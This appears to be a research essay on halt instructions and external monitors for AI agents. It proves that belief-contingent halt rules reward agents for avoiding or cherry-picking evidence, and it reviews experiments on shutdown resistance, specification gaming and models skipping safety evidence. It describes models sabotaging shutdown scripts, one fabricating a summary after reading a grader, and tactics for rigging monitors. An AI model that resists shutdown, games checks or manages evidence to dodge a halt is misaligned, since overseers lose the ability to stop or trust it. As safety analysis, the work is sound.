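# External monitors for flaws in an AI agent's plans, and the agent's incentives towards them

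## The instruction to halt on finding a flaw

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal over many steps and chooses its own actions, such as writing code, running commands, searching the web or sending messages. Its designers may want it to stop if the goal or the plan turns out to be wrong. One way to arrange this is to give the agent an instruction such as "halt if you believe the plan is flawed". A flaw is a defect in the agent's goal or plan that would make its human principals, the people it acts for, want it to stop. The instruction is belief-contingent, meaning that the agent's belief triggers it, so a flaw the agent never notices does not lead to a halt. An alternative is to leave detection to an external monitor, which is a person, program or model outside the agent whose verdict, rather than the agent's belief, triggers the halt.

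Both arrangements address the worry that designers will not get the goal right in advance. The obstacle for both is that an agent can usually achieve its goal better if it keeps running.

### Goals that miss what their designers want

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026), a collection of documented surprises from machine learning, describes an experiment in which Dario Amodei and colleagues trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. They used reinforcement learning, a method in which a program learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. Human players understand that the aim is to finish ahead of the other boats, but the game also gives points for hitting targets along the track. The researchers used the game's score as the reward because they assumed that a high score would go with finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in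 a circle and knock over three targets just as they reappeared. Despite catching fire, ramming other boats and going the wrong way round the track, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

This was excellent play by the measure its trainers had chosen. Dharna and colleagues point out that the scoring rule alone did not produce the circling, since the agent would probably not have learned to circle if the targets had been in slightly different places or if there had been no lagoon. A designer could not have predicted the circling from the rule alone. A stopping rule that operates while the agent works is therefore appealing, even when the goal was designed with care. In *Corrigibility*, which set the terms for much later work on switching agents off, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) expect the problem to grow with ability, since a more capable system has options that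 its programmers never considered.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) compares two evaluations of an agent's behaviour π: G_H(π), by the objective people had in mind, and G_S(π), by the criterion they wrote down. The two can differ harmlessly, but the difference matters when maximising G_S can select behaviour that violates what people intended.

Sometimes a small difference is enough for that. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes a world with three states. The first is a resting state with a reward of 0. From there the agent can move to a stepping stone, where the reward is −1 per step, and then to a goal, which gives a large reward M and returns the agent to the resting state for a long wait. The best policy is to keep cycling through the three states. Suppose the designers instead assign the stepping stone a reward of M/20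 because they know it leads somewhere good. If the wait is long enough, an agent that maximises its average reward will go to the stepping stone and stay there, because M/20 at every step averages more than an occasional M. Its true reward is then −1 per step, the worst possible average. The proof covers only this example, but the underlying mistake of rewarding a means as if it were an end is easy to make.

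Language models may not escape this problem just because they grasp what people mean. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, makes a case that they do. He asked GPT-4o to imagine that its sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and then asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave the obvious moral reasons. But an answer about a hypothetical case is weak evidence of how a model will act on a task. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, tested frontier models of the 2025 generation in eight settings where an unintended action would score well. Every model took such actions at least some of the time in most of the settings. In one setting, a model's valid sales could not meet its quota, but it could reach the quota by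 logging an invalid sale. In another, Claude Sonnet 3.7 found that the article file it had to summarise was empty, read the grading script, saw that the script checked only the format, and made up a summary.

The same researchers tried giving models a way to bail out of tasks they could not complete, which is much like an instruction to halt. This option and explicit warnings against particular exploits substantially reduced the rate of gaming but did not eliminate it.

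*Detect Goodhart and shut down*, a post on an online forum about AI alignment, makes a more elaborate proposal, which is to describe the desired outcome in more ways than necessary and withhold some of the descriptions from the planner. (Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) If the task is to bring someone coffee, the planner might be given a single condition, that hot coffee is on the desk within five minutes. The designers withhold other conditions, which are that the building's energy and water use stays normal, nobody hears loud noises, and the number of people in the house does not change. If a plan meets the stated condition but breaks a withheld one, it has probably exploited a gap in the specification, and the agent should shut down.

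A commenter on the post objected that people often want clever, unexpected solutions from an AI system, and that checks based on what designers expect to see will stop those as well. Under the definition given above, a plan that would surprise its principals and please them has no flaw, so stopping it would be an error that deprives them of a plan they would have liked.

The post builds the condition into the goal itself rather than relying on a belief-contingent instruction. The agent's goal is to pursue g if g is correctly specified, and otherwise to shut down. This goal is fact-conditional because its content depends on whether g is correctly specified, not on whether the agent believes it is.

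### Expected utility and credence

To work out what an agent gains or loses under either kind of rule, one needs a way of scoring choices whose results are uncertain. The usual one is expected utility. A utility is a number that measures how strongly the chooser prefers an outcome, and the expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability given the act:

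EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Carrying the umbrella has utility 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it at home has utility 0 if it rains and 10 if it stays dry, so its expected utility is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, and the walker should take the umbrella. If the utilities are instead 4 for carrying it, 2 for getting wet and 8 for walking dry without it, the order of preference is the same, but leaving it has expected utility 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the walker should leave it at home. The right choice therefore depends on the distances between utilities as well as their order. For an agent facing a possible halt, it matters how much worse the halt is than carrying on.

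The probabilities here are usually the chooser's degrees of belief, or credences. Someone who is 80 percent confident that it will rain has a credence of 0.8 in rain, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* defines the term. A belief-contingent instruction can then require the agent to halt if its credence in a flaw exceeds a numerical threshold.

Expected utility theory is an idealisation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), it remains the prevailing theory of how to choose means to one's ends. But it faces several challenges, including aversion to risk, and philosophers disagree about how well it fits artificial agents. The model is useful to the extent that an agent acts as if it calculated expected utilities, whether or not it literally does.

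It also explains why an agent that discovers a mistake in its goal will not stop for that reason alone. Suppose the agent maximises a utility function U, but its designers meant to give it U*. The agent compares all its options using U. As Soares and colleagues observe, even an agent that can work out that its programmers intended U* has, by default, a reason to stop them from replacing U, because a future in which it pursues U* usually scores poorly under U. Designers who want the agent to halt therefore have to instruct it to do so or build in a mechanism that halts it.

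### Why most goals favour staying on

In 2008 Steve Omohundro argued that almost any goal-directed system will have a reason to avoid being turned off. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) summarises his case with a chess program whose only purpose is to win, which it cannot do if somebody turns it off mid-game. Stuart Russell's version, quoted in Thornley's *The shutdown problem* (2024), is that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

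Suppose an agent assigns utility u to carrying on and s to a halt, and the chance of a halt is p. Its expected utility is (1 − p)u + ps, which equals u − p(u − s). Whenever u is greater than s, lowering p raises the expected utility. An agent can therefore have an incentive to avoid being halted without fearing death or wanting to survive, simply because it is less likely to reach its goal if it is stopped.

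Thornley proves a more general result, which also covers agents that do not maximise expected utility. In his model, an agent can leave a shutdown button alone, try to prevent people from pressing it, or try to cause them to press it. Given certain conditions on the agent's preferences, an agent that prefers the button unpressed will try to prevent people from pressing it, and one that prefers it pressed will try to cause them to press it. One of these conditions is that the agent does not care for its own sake whether it has tampered with the button, so the result does not cover agents that do care. Thornley also proves that the more weight an agent gives to later outcomes, the more it will sacrifice now to influence the button later.

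Thorstad objects that even if staying on would help an agent reach a goal, it does not follow that the agent will try to stay on. Money would help him with many of his aims, he writes, but he still would not rob a bank, because he has other aims too. An artificial agent might likewise care about human wishes as well as its task. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reports that J. Dmitri Gallow goes further, arguing that if an agent's desires are picked at random, decision theory gives no better than even odds that its choices will favour its own survival. These are good objections to the idea that every intelligent machine will try to preserve itself, but they are weaker when an agent's designers have given it one objective, which it can score on only by finishing a job.

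Experiments suggest that some language models resist being shut down, and that how often they do so depends on the model and the wording of its instructions. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, reviews a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a shutdown script. Three models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got round the script in 88 to 95 percent of trials. When a prompt told them to comply with shutdown requests, the rate fell to 0 percent for GPT-5 and 2 percent for o3, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later tested three models with a still clearer instruction, which explained how to let the shutdown happen, and found that none of them resisted.

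Newer models mostly stop when told to. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted stop requests into recorded sessions of agents at work and gave seven models a tool to check that each request came from their authorised operator. In 63,000 trials, the models failed to comply 0.8 percent of the time on one set of coding tasks, 1.4 percent on recorded conversations with developers and 3.6 percent on command-line tasks, where the worst model, Qwen 3.8 27B, reached 11.7 percent. Some of the non-compliance looks like caution about impostors. On the command-line tasks, the most common stated reason for carrying on was that the request seemed suspicious. In a smaller trial without the checking tool, Fable 5, which had always complied on those tasks, failed to stop in 23 percent of cases.

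Other refusals fit Omohundro's argument better. Kimi K3 confirmed that a request was genuine but still put off stopping, saying that "the task fix is complete and unsubmitted". In the developer conversations, 61 percent of the non-compliant responses came after a successful check. A stated reason doesn't prove a motive, as Biyani and colleagues acknowledge, but unfinished work is the kind of reason for continuing that Omohundro's argument predicts.

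In all of these tests, someone else decides that the agent should stop, and the agent either obeys or does not. With a belief-contingent instruction, the agent's own inquiries determine whether the order to stop takes effect, so an agent could obey the instruction fully and still influence whether it halts.

### An illustration: the software release

The following case is an illustration, and its numbers are invented. An agent prepares a software release. Its objective scores the result like this:

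| | The release ships | The agent halts |
|---|---|---|
| The release is sound | 100 | 0 |
| The release has a flaw | 100 | 0 |

The two rows are identical, which is the defect in the specification. The designers would rather have no release than a flawed one, but their objective gives the maximum score for any release, flawed or not. To compensate, they instruct the agent to halt if its credence in a flaw exceeds 0.5.

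The chance of a flaw is 0.3, and the agent's credence matches it. This is below the threshold of 0.5, so the instruction does not yet require a halt. The agent can also run a test that takes no time, loses it no points, and reports a flaw if and only if there is one. After the test, the agent's credence will be either 1 or 0. The instruction does not require the agent to run the test. We assume the agent is obedient in the narrow sense that it halts if its credence passes 0.5.

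Does an agent instructed to halt on finding a flaw gain by not testing for one? If an external detector looks for the flaw and triggers the halt, does that gain disappear? What incentives does the agent then have towards the detector?

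## When an agent is better off not knowing

The agent preparing the software release is better off not running a test before it decides whether to ship, even though the test is free and accurate. This is surprising, because in 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that someone who maximises expected utility never does worse, on average, by making a free observation before choosing. His proof helps explain why the release agent is an exception.

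### Good's theorem

Good was answering a puzzle that the philosopher A. J. Ayer had raised ten years earlier. If probability is a relation between a statement and a body of evidence, then the probability that a horse called Eclipse will win is one number given only that the champion jockey is riding, and another given that fact and many others. Both numbers are correct relative to their evidence, and the puzzle was why anyone should prefer to bet on the second. Good answered that bets based on more evidence have an expected utility at least as high as bets based on less. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the same idea to several earlier writers, including the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, who published a version in 1931, and Frank Ramsey, who left one in an unpublished note.

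In the umbrella example, a walker without a forecast does best to take the umbrella and gets a utility of 5. With a perfect forecast, the walker can leave it at home on dry days, which raises the expected utility to 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7. The value of information is the expected utility with it minus the expected utility without it, which here is 2.

For the general proof, let the acts be A_1, A_2 and so on, and let u_ij be the utility of act A_j if hypothesis H_i is true. The observation will have one of several results, E_1, E_2 and so on. Someone who chooses now gets

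max_j Σ_i P(H_i) u_ij

and someone who observes first expects

Σ_k P(E_k) max_j Σ_i P(H_i | E_k) u_ij

P(H_i) is the average of the probabilities P(H_i | E_k), weighted by the probability of each result. Both expressions therefore add up the same quantities, f(j, k) = P(E_k) Σ_i P(H_i | E_k) u_ij. Someone who chooses now must pick one act j for all results, and gets max_j Σ_k f(j, k). Someone who observes first can pick the best act for each result, and gets Σ_k max_j f(j, k). A sum of maxima is never smaller than the maximum of the sums, which completes the proof. The two are equal only if one act is best for every result.

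In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow compare this to setting taxes. A government that can choose a different tax regime for each American state will raise total income at least as much as one that must choose a single regime for the whole country, because it can choose the same regime everywhere.

The proof assumes that the observation takes no money or time, causes no missed opportunities, and does not affect the events on which the acts' success depends. It also assumes that the chooser updates by conditionalisation, so after learning E_k the new credence in H_i is the old conditional probability P(H_i | E_k), and then chooses whichever act has the highest expected utility. Finally, it assumes that the same acts are available before and after the observation.

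Philosophers have found cases where one of the premises of Good's theorem fails. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, a reader would enjoy a crime novel more than a biography, but would prefer the biography after reading a plot summary that reveals the villain. The reader is better off without the summary, even if it is free, because knowing the plot makes the novel less enjoyable. Ahmed and Salow describe a clock with one hand, sixty positions and no markings. At a glance, a person can narrow the hand's position down to three neighbouring numbers. If the hand points at an odd number, two of the three candidates are even, so the glance makes the wrong answer look more likely. The reverse happens if the number is even. Someone who will bet on odd or even should therefore not look. This case depends on the disputed assumption that people cannot always tell what their evidence is.

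Neither complication applies to the release agent. Its test is accurate, the agent knows the result after seeing it, and knowing the result does not change the score for shipping.

### What the halt rule takes away

The release agent scores 100 for shipping and 0 for halting, whether or not there is a flaw. If it had no instruction to halt, it would ship after either test result, so the test would be worth nothing to it. This is consistent with Good's theorem, under which information can be useless but not harmful.

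Under the instruction, the agent ships the release untested, because its credence in a flaw is 0.3, below the threshold of 0.5. Its expected value is 100. If it runs the test first, there is a 0.7 chance that the release is sound and ships, and a 0.3 chance that the agent finds a flaw and must halt. Its expected value is then 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 0 = 70, so the value of information is 70 − 100 = −30.

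The premise that fails is that the agent's options stay fixed. Before the test, the agent may ship or halt. After a bad result, it may only halt, even though shipping is still worth 100 by its own objective. Trimmer, McElreath and colleagues explain in *The Zoo of Models of Deliberate Ignorance* that in standard models a person can ignore useless data. Here, the halt rule forbids the agent from ignoring a bad result.

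One could also say that the test was never free, since the agent loses 30 points from it in expectation. Good's theorem would then still hold but not apply here, because it covers only free information. The agent's incentive is the same under either description.

For any investigation that an agent starts with its credence below the threshold, let r be the chance that the investigation pushes its credence over the threshold, u the utility of shipping and s the utility of halting. The value of information is then −r(u − s). The difference u − s also gives an ordinary agent a reason to avoid being switched off, but here the agent can lower the chance of a halt by not investigating, without resisting or disobeying anyone.

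A better test is therefore worse for the agent. A test that catches only half of all flaws, and never flags a sound release, leads to a halt 15 percent of the time, so its value is −15, compared with −30 for the perfect test. The same pattern occurs in chance-constrained programming, where a planner looks for the best plan among those that satisfy some condition with at least a given probability, much as the agent may ship only if a flaw is not too probable. R. A. Blau (1974), in *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis*, gave an example in which sample information had a negative value and perfect information had an even lower one.

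The loss depends on the agent's initial credence in a flaw. Suppose it is 0.6 instead of 0.3. Without the test, the agent has to halt and scores 0. With the test, it has a 0.4 chance of learning that the release is sound, so its expected score is 40 and the value of information is +40. An agent under this rule therefore has a reason to avoid the test when it is fairly confident in its plan and to run it when it is not. The first case is more worrying for its designers, because a confident agent will go ahead unchecked.

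### Choosing the evidence

An obvious repair is to order the agent to run a test. The agent then has a reason to care which test it runs.

Suppose the agent's credence in a flaw is again 0.3, and it picks a test that can show a release is sound but never that it is flawed. The test clears half of all sound releases and gives no result for any other release. It clears the release with probability 0.35. Otherwise, the agent's credence in a flaw rises to 0.3 / 0.65, or about 0.46, which is still below the threshold. The agent therefore ships every time, even though it ran the test as ordered and updated its beliefs correctly.

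The agent can do all this without deceiving itself. *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, an essay on probability, explains that no plan for gathering evidence can raise one's confidence on average, because any chance of a confirming result is balanced by a chance of a disconfirming one. In the example, the possible credences of 0 and 0.46, weighted by their probabilities, average 0.3. But a halt rule with a threshold of 0.5 depends only on whether the credence passes that threshold, and the agent can affect this by choosing how far a test can move its beliefs.

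The effect is larger if the agent starts with a credence of 0.6 that a release is flawed. The perfect test would let it ship 40 percent of the time. The agent does better with a deliberately vague test that flags one in three flawed releases and no sound ones. This test flags 20 percent of all releases. The other 80 percent are equally likely to be flawed or sound, so the agent's credence falls to 0.5, which does not exceed the threshold, and it ships them. Its expected score is 80, and half of the releases it ships are flawed.

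An agent is "managing the news" when it steers what evidence appears in order to influence the verdict rather than to learn the truth. This differs from ignorance because the agent may gather a lot of evidence in the process.

Spiekermann and Weiss (2016), in *Objective and subjective compliance*, analyse a human case of the same kind. An employer who accepts the norm that good performance deserves a reward must decide on an employee's leaving bonus. Two honest clients could give references. One is the employee's friend, who sometimes replies if the work was good but never if it was bad. The other is a foe, who sometimes replies if the work was bad but never if it was good. An employer who wants to save money will write only to the foe, because a bad report permits a smaller bonus and silence changes nothing.

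This works only if what the employer owes depends on what the employer believes, and changes only when the employer is nearly certain. If the required bonus instead moved smoothly with the employer's credence, silence from the foe would raise the bonus slightly, and on average this would cancel the saving from a bad report. Spiekermann and Weiss prove that under such a smooth rule, an employer for whom each extra euro matters a little less than the one before would write to neither client. A halt rule with a threshold changes abruptly, so it rewards selective inquiry as well as ignorance.

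### Goals that depend on the facts

Spiekermann and Weiss contrast this employer with one who wants the bonus to match how well the employee really worked. The second employer cannot satisfy the norm by staying uncertain, and will write to both clients. They call people like the second employer objective compliers, and people who follow their beliefs subjective compliers. They prove that objective compliers will take all the free information they can get.

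A fact-conditional goal does the same for an artificial agent. Change the scores in the release example as follows:

| | The release ships | The agent halts |
|---|---|---|
| The release is sound | 100 | 40 |
| The release has a flaw | 0 | 40 |

There is no separate instruction to halt, and the chance of a flaw is still 0.3. Without a test, shipping is worth 0.7 × 100 = 70 and halting is worth 40, so the agent ships. If it tests, it ships the sound releases and halts the flawed ones, for an expected value of 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 40 = 82. The value of information is therefore 82 − 70 = +12.

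Good's premises now hold. After a bad result, the agent can still choose either act, and it halts because halting scores higher. A vague test doesn't help the agent either, since missed flaws lead it to ship some releases that score 0. The agent therefore benefits from ignorance under instructions that depend on its beliefs, such as the halt rule, but not under every conditional goal.

The value of the test depends on h, the score for halting. If h is below 70, the untested agent ships, and the test is worth 0.3h. If h is above 70, the untested agent halts, and the test is worth 0.7(100 − h) because it lets the agent ship when shipping is safe. The value peaks at 21, when h is 70, and falls to zero when h is 0 or 100. A designer who gives a halt the same score as a flawed release (h = 0) removes the agent's reason to avoid the test but gives it no reason to run it. Even a small delay would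 then be enough for the agent to skip the test.

The second table replaces the halt rule with a new set of scores, so it describes an agent with a different goal. It does not repair the rule, and someone still has to get the new goal into the agent. A similar replacement was disputed after Blau published his example. R. Jagannathan rewrote a chance-constrained problem as one of maximising a utility function, and the negative values disappeared. *Response to “Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models”* objects that the rewritten problem is not equivalent to the original, so Blau's example stands.

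### A proposal for building one

*Detect Goodhart and shut down* describes how designers might install its fact-conditional goal, "g if g is correctly specified, else shutdown". Here, u stands for this whole goal, and q stands for the conditions that the designers withhold from the planner.

The agent in this proposal has two parts. One is a world model, which predicts whether a given plan would achieve a given goal. The other is an optimiser, which searches for a plan that the world model predicts will succeed. The designers add a variable to the world model, here called c, that stands for "g is correctly specified". The agent then proceeds as follows:

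1. The optimiser looks for a plan that achieves u. Since u depends on c, and the agent does not yet know whether c is true, a good plan begins by finding out.
2. To find out, the agent considers a counterfactual. If the optimiser were to run right now with g alone as its goal, what plan would it produce?
3. The agent uses its world model to predict whether that plan would also satisfy q.
4. If it would, the agent takes this as evidence that g is correctly specified, and pursues g. If it would not, the agent shuts down.

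The hypothetical planner in the second step must not know that anyone will check its plan, or it may produce a plan designed to pass the check. The post assumes that designers can keep this knowledge from the planner.

The agent must also treat c as a fact that it cannot influence, like a logical truth or a past event. A historian, for example, can look for evidence about who won a battle, but gains nothing by trying to change who won. If the agent thought it could change c, it would push c towards the value that gave it higher utility. For the same reason, the counterfactual test must be the only evidence that can change the agent's credence in c. The post suggests assigning extra utility to shutdown as a precaution, so that if the agent did rig the test, it would rig it in favour of stopping.

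### Whether the agent would rig the test

A commenter on the post doubted that an agent could believe this about c and still have accurate beliefs about everything else. A capable agent will know that it can influence whether its plan passes the check, so if it also believes that it cannot, its beliefs are inconsistent. It might resolve the conflict by concluding that it can influence the result, which defeats the scheme, or by adopting a false belief about how the world works, which could be dangerous in other ways.

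The post's author replied that the agent needs no false beliefs. It knows that it could rig the test but does not want to. Similarly, a patient could tamper with a medical test to get a negative result, but would not, because the result determines what the patient should do next.

The commenter then asked how to express the goal as a ranking of outcomes. A useful agent must prefer some plans to others, so suppose it prefers plan A+ to plan A when both pass the check. Suppose also that its preferences are complete, meaning that for any two outcomes it either prefers one or ranks them equal. Shutdown then cannot rank equal to both plans. If shutdown ranks equal to A, the agent prefers A+ to shutdown, so it has a motive to help A+ pass. If shutdown ranks equal to A+, the agent prefers shutdown to A, so it has a motive to make A fail. The commenter proposed giving the agent incomplete preferences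 instead. The commenter also rejected the comparison with medicine, because patients want accurate results in order to be well, whereas accurate results about a plan are useful to an agent only if it already wants what people want, which can't be assumed.

According to the rejoinder, the agent may well prefer that c be true, just as a patient hopes for a good test result. It still won't interfere with the test, because u is designed so that knowing the truth about c helps the agent achieve u, even if g is badly specified.

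The release example can help settle part of this. Suppose the agent that scores 100, 0 and 40 rigs the test so that every release passes. If its score depends on whether the release is really sound, rigging the test hurts the agent, as the author claims, because it then ships everything and its expected score falls from 82 to 70. But if the designers had no way to write "sound" into the goal and wrote "passes the test" instead, the agent gets 100 for shipping anything that passes, and rigging the test raises its expected score from 82 to 100.

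The medical comparison therefore holds if c refers to the fact itself, but not if it refers to the evidence for that fact. Even when c refers to the fact, the commenter's argument about preferences has some force, because an agent that scores more when c is true has a reason to make c true if it can. This is harmless for a software release, where it would mean fixing the bugs, but it may not be for a goal. If "correctly specified" means that g matches what people want, the agent could make g correct by changing what they want. Defining the term by what the designers wanted on the day they wrote g would prevent this, because the agent can't change what they wanted in the past.

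A large engineering problem remains. The author acknowledges that specifying this kind of belief in an advanced system's world model could be very difficult. The proposal also assumes that the agent has a world model to which designers can add a variable, and that its goal is stored separately. Agents built on language models get their behaviour from training, and nobody knows how to write such a condition into them and confirm that it is there. A designer who could do so reliably would already have solved much of the problem that the halt was meant to guard against.

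An external monitor is attractive because nobody has to change the agent's objective, although somebody must be able to test the release and stop the agent. The objective therefore still favours shipping over halting.

### Other reasons for not looking

An agent may skip a test because running it takes too much effort, not because it is protecting itself from a halt. Brown and Walasek, in *Models of Deliberate Ignorance in Individual Choice*, define deliberate ignorance as a choice not to seek or use information that takes almost no effort to get and could be of great benefit. This excludes too much effort, the most common reason for not looking. An agent with the fact-conditional goal above would skip a test if running it used up 15 points, because the result is worth only 12. Its designers could change this by making the test use fewer points, but that wouldn't change the choice of an agent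 that would lose 30 points by learning the result.

People also avoid information because it would upset them. Someone with one parent who carries the mutation for Huntington's disease, an incurable brain disorder, has a 50 percent chance of having inherited it. A genetic test would settle the question, but some people prefer to remain uncertain. In Trimmer and colleagues' model of the same choice for HIV, which is treatable, a person stays untested if the distress of dwelling on a bad result outweighs the benefit of treatment and the satisfaction of knowing. In both cases, the belief itself affects the person's utility. The release agent's objective gives no points for beliefs, so the agent doesn't have this reason to avoid information.

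A third motive for not knowing is to keep thinking well of oneself. The best-known evidence comes from an experiment that Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang published in 2007. Each participant chose between two options that paid both the participant and a stranger. In the basic version, option A paid the participant $6 and the stranger $1, while option B paid them $5 each, and 74 percent chose B. In another version, the participant's payments were the same but the stranger's were hidden. The stranger's payments were equally likely to be as before or swapped, so that A paid the stranger $5 and B paid $1. Participants could find out which for free by clicking a button.

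Grossman and Hua (2025), in *Willful ignorance in social decisions*, report that 44 percent of participants did not click to reveal the payments. According to Spiekermann and Weiss, 86 percent of those who stayed ignorant chose option A. The result has held up well across 14 published studies using the same game. Grossman and Hua count 1,492 of 3,332 people (45 percent) who stayed ignorant, although the rate in individual studies ranged from 16 to 73 percent. The rate dropped sharply in one experiment when participants had to choose actively whether to look, and dropped again when the payments appeared by default. Some of the ignorance may also be inattention.

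Dana, Weber and Kuang concluded that many people care less about fair outcomes than about not appearing unfair, to themselves or to others. Spiekermann and Weiss offer a simpler explanation that involves no self-deception. If people accept a norm such as "do not take the extra dollar if you know that it hurts someone", clicking the button can only add to their obligations. On this explanation, the participants closely resemble the release agent, because they follow a rule that depends on their beliefs and avoid beliefs that would make it require more of them. The original experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations, because it offered only information that might make a selfish choice harder to justify. Spiekermann and Weiss ran an experiment that also offered information that could make a selfish choice easier to justify, and found evidence that people seek the second kind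 of information and avoid the first.

An experimenter can separate these motives more easily in an artificial agent. One way is to show the agent the test result for free. An agent that had skipped the test to save resources would now read the result, while one avoiding a halt would give up as much as 30 points to leave it unread. Another way is to remove only the instruction to halt. An agent that was avoiding a halt would then no longer give up anything to stay ignorant, but one that disliked bad news for its own sake still would.

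## Whether current language models avoid evidence that could stop them

*Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026) used a benchmark called SAFE to compare how often four language models looked at safety evidence when they had to act on it and when they did not. One model, o3, often declined free evidence when a finding could get its project cancelled. The other three did so rarely or never. Most of the evidence that the models skipped was not free.

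### The choice to inspect or skip

Each SAFE scenario gives the model a professional role, such as a clinical director who must decide whether to launch an emergency triage assistant. The model can inspect safety evidence first or launch immediately. A successful launch scores 100 points, a launch that later fails scores −150, and a delayed or cancelled launch scores 0. If the model inspects the evidence, it learns of a specific issue and then chooses whether to halt, proceed or apply a partial fix.

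Tafveez created 900 scenarios by combining five fields, three probabilities that the evidence contains an issue (10, 40 or 70 percent), four levels of severity, five stated consequences of asking for the evidence and three ways of presenting it. The mildest issue is a documentation error that affects nobody. The most severe is a bias that gives a protected demographic group an error rate 34 percent above the baseline. Four of the consequences are losses of 0, 10, 30 or 60 points. The fifth is possible cancellation.

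Each model faced every scenario five times. When the prompt offered a named report, Claude Opus 4.8 inspected it in 96.3 percent of trials, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 72.3 percent, GPT-5.5 in 68.4 percent and o3 in 48.3 percent.

A low rate does not by itself show avoidance. Unlike the release agent, which scores 100 even for a flawed release, a model in SAFE loses points if the launch fails, so a warning can be useful. Suppose an issue has probability p and always makes the launch fail. Skipping the report has an expected score of 100(1 − p) − 150p. Reading it for free and halting if it reveals the issue has an expected score of 100(1 − p). The report is worth the difference, 150p, which is 15 points when p is 10 percent, 60 when it is 40 percent and 105 when it is 70 percent. An agent that cared only about points would read a free report but would not give up 30 points for one worth 15. It would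 give up no points for a report on issues too minor to make the launch fail.

The models roughly followed this pattern. They inspected less as the charge rose, except for Opus 4.8, whose inspection rate stayed close to 100 percent. They also inspected more when the possible issue was worse. The rate rose from 15 percent at the lowest severity to 89 percent at the highest for o3, and from 39 percent to nearly 100 percent for GPT-5.5.

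The effect of probability is a better test of avoidance, because an agent that avoids bad news should look less often when bad news is more likely. Raising the probability of an issue from 10 to 70 percent instead increased the inspection rate from 60 to 81 percent in Sonnet 4.6, from 60 to 74 percent in GPT-5.5 and from 40 to 53 percent in o3. However, o3 looked slightly less often when the probability of an issue was 70 percent than when it was 40 percent.

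Tafveez considers these changes small for models that justify nearly all their choices by weighing costs against benefits, but they may be about the right size. If only medium- and high-severity issues make a launch fail, a perfect points-maximiser would change its choice in only a quarter of the cases with a numeric charge, those where the severity is medium or high and the charge is 30 or 60 points.

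### A duty to act on what the model finds

Tafveez ran a second experiment on 50 scenarios to separate the effect of losing points for looking at evidence from the effect of having to act on it. The model lost either 0 or 60 points for reviewing old project records. One version of the prompt let the model use its findings as it thought best. Another required it to address any problem before deployment and said this "may delay or cancel the project". A third kept this requirement but did not mention delay or cancellation.

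The version with the threat of cancellation is the closest to telling a model to halt if it finds a flaw, because the model has to act only on problems it discovers. The table gives the percentage of trials in which each model looked at the records.

| | GPT-5.5 | o3 | Opus 4.8 | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free, no duty | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Free, with a duty that may delay or cancel the project | 100 | 40 | 100 | 90 |
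| 60 points, no duty | 33 | 18 | 72 | 32 |

When Tafveez kept the duty to fix a problem but dropped the mention of delay and cancellation, the rate for free records went back up to 86 percent in o3 and 96 percent in Sonnet 4.6. So the threat to the launch deterred o3 much more than the duty to fix a problem did.

Tafveez concludes that this weakens the case for strategic ignorance, because the duty alone had little effect. But the theory of the release agent predicts that an agent will avoid a test when a bad result would stop it from scoring, whether or not it dislikes duties, and o3's behaviour fits that prediction. The disagreement is partly about whether "strategic ignorance" should cover an agent that is only protecting its score.

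o3 also stood out in further trials. Tafveez reran cases in which a model had skipped the records under a duty, this time without the duty. o3 now chose to look in 64 percent of its 25 cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 8 percent of 25, and GPT-5.5 in none of 23. Opus 4.8 had no such cases because it had never skipped the records in the relevant conditions.

A charge of 60 points deterred every model more than the duty did, so the cost of looking was the commoner reason for skipping.

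Even for o3, the experiment is an imperfect test of the theory. Suppose the records reveal a problem 40 percent of the time, the problem is too minor to make the launch fail, and the duty always leads to cancellation. Checking the records then lowers the expected score from 100 to 60, much as testing does for the release agent. But if the problem would have made the launch fail, halting saves the model 150 points, so the duty doesn't lower its score. The 50 scenarios included low, medium and high severities, so they mixed cases where the theory predicts avoidance with cases where it doesn't. A sharper experiment would give a flawed launch the full 100 points.

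### Warnings that increased inspection

In the main set of scenarios, a threat of cancellation seemed to encourage models to ask for the report rather than deter them. Some prompts replaced the points penalty with a warning that asking for the report would trigger a mandatory review, which could end in cancellation. An agent that wants to protect its launch should find this more worrying than a duty to fix problems, because the request triggers the review whatever the report contains. Yet GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 asked for the report almost every time, and o3 also asked more often than it did when there was a points penalty.

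Part of this increase may reflect the missing charge, but that can't explain a similar result in the second experiment, where the charge stayed at 60 points. Adding the duty and the threat of cancellation raised inspection from 33 to 55 percent in GPT-5.5 and from 72 to 96 percent in Opus 4.8. Tafveez suggests that the language of obligation makes inspection look required rather than optional, but the experiment did not test this separately. The models may also have treated the duty as a sign that the risk was serious.

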